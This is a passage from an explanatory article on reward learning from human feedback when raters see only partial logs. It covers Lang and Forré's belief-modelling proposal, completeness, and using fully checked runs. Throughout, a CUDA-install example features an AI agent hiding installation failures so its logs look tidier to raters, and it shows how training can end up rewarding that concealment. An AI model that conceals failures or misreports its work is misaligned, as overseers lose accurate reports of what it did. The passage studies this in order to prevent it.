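|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

In the third row, raters would strongly prefer the visible failure if they read carefully, but they mostly pick the log that looks tidier. The labels don't determine which log is better. Comparing three logs in pairs gives only three numbers, while the model has eight unknowns: two value gaps, three attention multipliers and three defaults.

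Collecting more labels on the same pair doesn't help. Xing shows this with Fisher information, which measures how much a label narrows down unknown quantities. For a pair with value gap Δ, each label is informative only about the sum η + βΔ. More labels make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they can't distinguish between explanations that give the same sum. A larger reward model or a prior over values doesn't solve the problem either. A prior would make the learner choose one explanation, but the labels couldn't show whether it was right.

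If defaults are ruled out, the majority choice shows which option in a pair is better, but not by how much, because any size of gap fits the labels with a suitable β. In the CUDA task, the labels would show that success is better than stopping, and that stopping is better than a visible failure. The chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile could still be anywhere between 0 and 1 (derived here).

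According to Lang and colleagues' summary, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) reached the related and more general conclusion that one can't learn both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, reversing the sign of every value and of β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a person who reliably picks what they want looks the same as one who wants the opposite and reliably picks wrong. Xing's model excludes that explanation by requiring β to be zero or more, but the defaults still allow other reversals.

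Unknown beliefs add to the problem, since raters with different penalties r and different suspicions can give identical labels. Estimating each rater's reliability doesn't resolve this, because the estimates rest on further assumptions, such as that all raters share the same values. A learner must get the information it needs about the evaluator from a source other than the comparisons.

### Beliefs about features

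Even if a developer could study the evaluator separately, nobody could write down the matrix B for a long, open-ended task. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, the general properties people care about. A run's return is the sum of its features' strengths, each weighted by the value the person puts on that feature. The evaluator judges a log by the same sum, but uses the strengths they believe the features have instead of the true ones.

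Applied to the CUDA task with p_H = 0.3 and r = 5, four features are enough (worked here).

| Log | Drivers installed | CUDA works | Installation failed | Failure concealed | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure without drivers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Visible failure with drivers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Only the driver message | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2 |

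The first three rows give −5 for a failure, 1 for the drivers and 10 for CUDA. The last row then gives −5 for concealment. Applying these values to what really happened in a hidden failure gives 1 − 5 − 5 = −9, which is correct.

This recovers what the earlier learner couldn't because "CUDA works" has the same value whichever command the agent used, and because Lang and Forré's main theory assumes that the evaluator can put an absolute number on each log, so a run with none of the features is worth 0. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the values, which can change what the learner favors. If every apparent value were 1 higher, the learner would infer −4 for a failure, 11 for CUDA and −2.7 for concealment, and would favor an attempt whenever p was above 0.27 instead of 1/3 (calculated here). Lang and Forré warn about this problem. Their guarantee for comparisons requires the feature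 strengths to add up to the same total for every run and every log, and the internal features of language models usually don't meet that condition.

The features must also satisfy a condition called completeness. In its simplest form, the true features of every possible run must equal a weighted sum of the features the evaluator infers from the various logs. The evaluator therefore has to notice every kind of problem at least sometimes.

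They illustrate this with a person who reviews blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability, the feedback is compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding a single block in which the reviewer spots a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misjudges the other block. With made-up numbers, if the reviewer rates the misjudged block 3 and an otherwise identical block with an obvious vulnerability −7, the learner infers that a vulnerability lowers a block's value by 10 and corrects the first rating to −7.

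This is much more realistic than requiring an evaluator who sees everything, but the learner still needs information about which vulnerabilities the reviewer missed.

### A model that only has to cover the true one

Nobody has a list of the features that a real person uses, so Lang and Forré require less than the true model of the evaluator. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any values that the true model allows, some setting of the substitute produces the same returns and the same feedback. They prove that if the substitute covers the true model and is complete, the learner recovers the true returns without knowing the true model.

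A richer substitute model is more likely to cover the true model, but its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's, so it is less likely to be complete.

Lang and Forré show the tension in a small example. A robot hand moves on a two-by-two grid and should press a button when it is on the button's square. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A substitute model with a separate reward for every arrangement of hand and button covers the true model but isn't complete. Adding 1 to the reward for pressing in some arrangement and subtracting 1 in its mirror image would leave the feedback unchanged, because the two look alike from below. Requiring equal rewards for rotated and mirrored arrangements removes the ambiguity, but this is safe only because the evaluator doesn't care about orientation.

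For realistic tasks, they propose using a large language model's internal activity as the features. This would cover the true model if a fixed linear formula could translate that activity into the evaluator's concepts. There is some reason to hope it could, since interpretability researchers have found many human concepts represented in roughly this way.

The method needs two versions of the language model. The first takes the log as input and represents what the evaluator believes. The learner uses the evaluator's feedback to fit values to this version's features. The second takes the full record as input, and the learner applies the same values to its features to score what really happened.

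The hard part is getting the first version to believe what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and suggest three ways to do it:

- If the log simply lacks information, so that greater ability doesn't help anyone to interpret it, use the same model for both roles and show it only the log during training.
- Instruct the model to think about the log as a typical human evaluator would, or train it to do so.
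- Use an earlier and less capable version of the model, in the hope that it has the same blind spots.

A more capable model can recover people's values less accurately if the developer assumes that the evaluator understands as much as the model does. Suppose that, in the CUDA task, the evaluator sees a silent log, puts the probability of a hidden failure at 0.3, and rates the log −2. The model accounts for the agent's habits and puts that probability at 0.9. If the evaluator is assumed to share the model's estimate, the rating makes sense only if concealment is worth +1.7. The model therefore infers that people like concealment and values a hidden failure at −2.3, against −4 for a visible one. Training on these values teaches the agent to hide its errors (calculated here).

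Instructions may not prevent this, because the method relies on the language model's internal activity. Lang and Forré point out that this activity can still track the truth while the model imitates a person in its answers. They present the proposal as preliminary and run no experiments on it. Experiments still need to establish whether a linear translation exists for the features that matter, whether it carries over the evaluator's mistakes as well as the facts, and how much the unknown constant matters when the feedback consists of comparisons.

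### What fully checked runs could add

A developer can also collect more informative evaluations instead of refining the model of the evaluator. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap evaluations based on partial views with costly ones based on the full record, and cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) on finding the best trade-off between the two.

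The CUDA task shows why a few hard-to-get labels might help a lot. Suppose an inspector tells raters exactly what happened in some runs, and take β = 1, p_H = 0.3 and r = 5. Comparing a confirmed honest stop with a visible failure shows that stopping is better by 5. Since the silent log looks worth −2, a learner that knows p_H can then work out that a hidden failure is worth −9.

If the inspector also confirms some hidden failures, the learner can infer p_H, the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure, instead of being told it. The checked runs show that stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −9. The silent log looks worth −2 to the evaluator, so p_H must be (1 + 2)/(1 + 9) = 0.3 (worked here).

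Developers also have to record which labels came from checked runs. Otherwise training can still reward hiding, as it did when raters' discoveries went unrecorded.

The number of checked comparisons a developer needs depends on what the developer wants to learn. Raters who know what happened prefer the visible failure to the hidden one 99.3% of the time, so a handful of labels would usually be enough to choose between hiding and honest logging. Estimating the size of the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 600 comparisons (calculated here), because nearly all the labels are the same.

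Checked pairs can also help separate value from attention. Suppose raters choose the tidier of two equally good logs 55% of the time, and 67% of the time when it is also better by 5. The default is then 0.2 and the attention multiplier 0.1. If raters choose the tidier log 60% of the time in another pair, the learner can infer a gap of about 2, where an ordinary learner with β = 1 would infer 0.4 (calculated here). This works only if raters pay the same attention to checked pairs as to others, and they may well read more carefully where the difference is easy to see. Response times could also help measure attention, though the evidence from preference data is mixed.

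Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the AI system about what it did. This would avoid having to model human beliefs, but it would require finding out what the system believes and translating that into human terms, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

An inspector can confirm whether CUDA works in a minute, but may not be able to establish everything an agent did to a large codebase, even in a day. The checked runs also show only how the agent behaves now. If later training leads it to a new way of hiding failures, those runs will contain no example of it, so developers would have to keep checking new runs as the agent changes.
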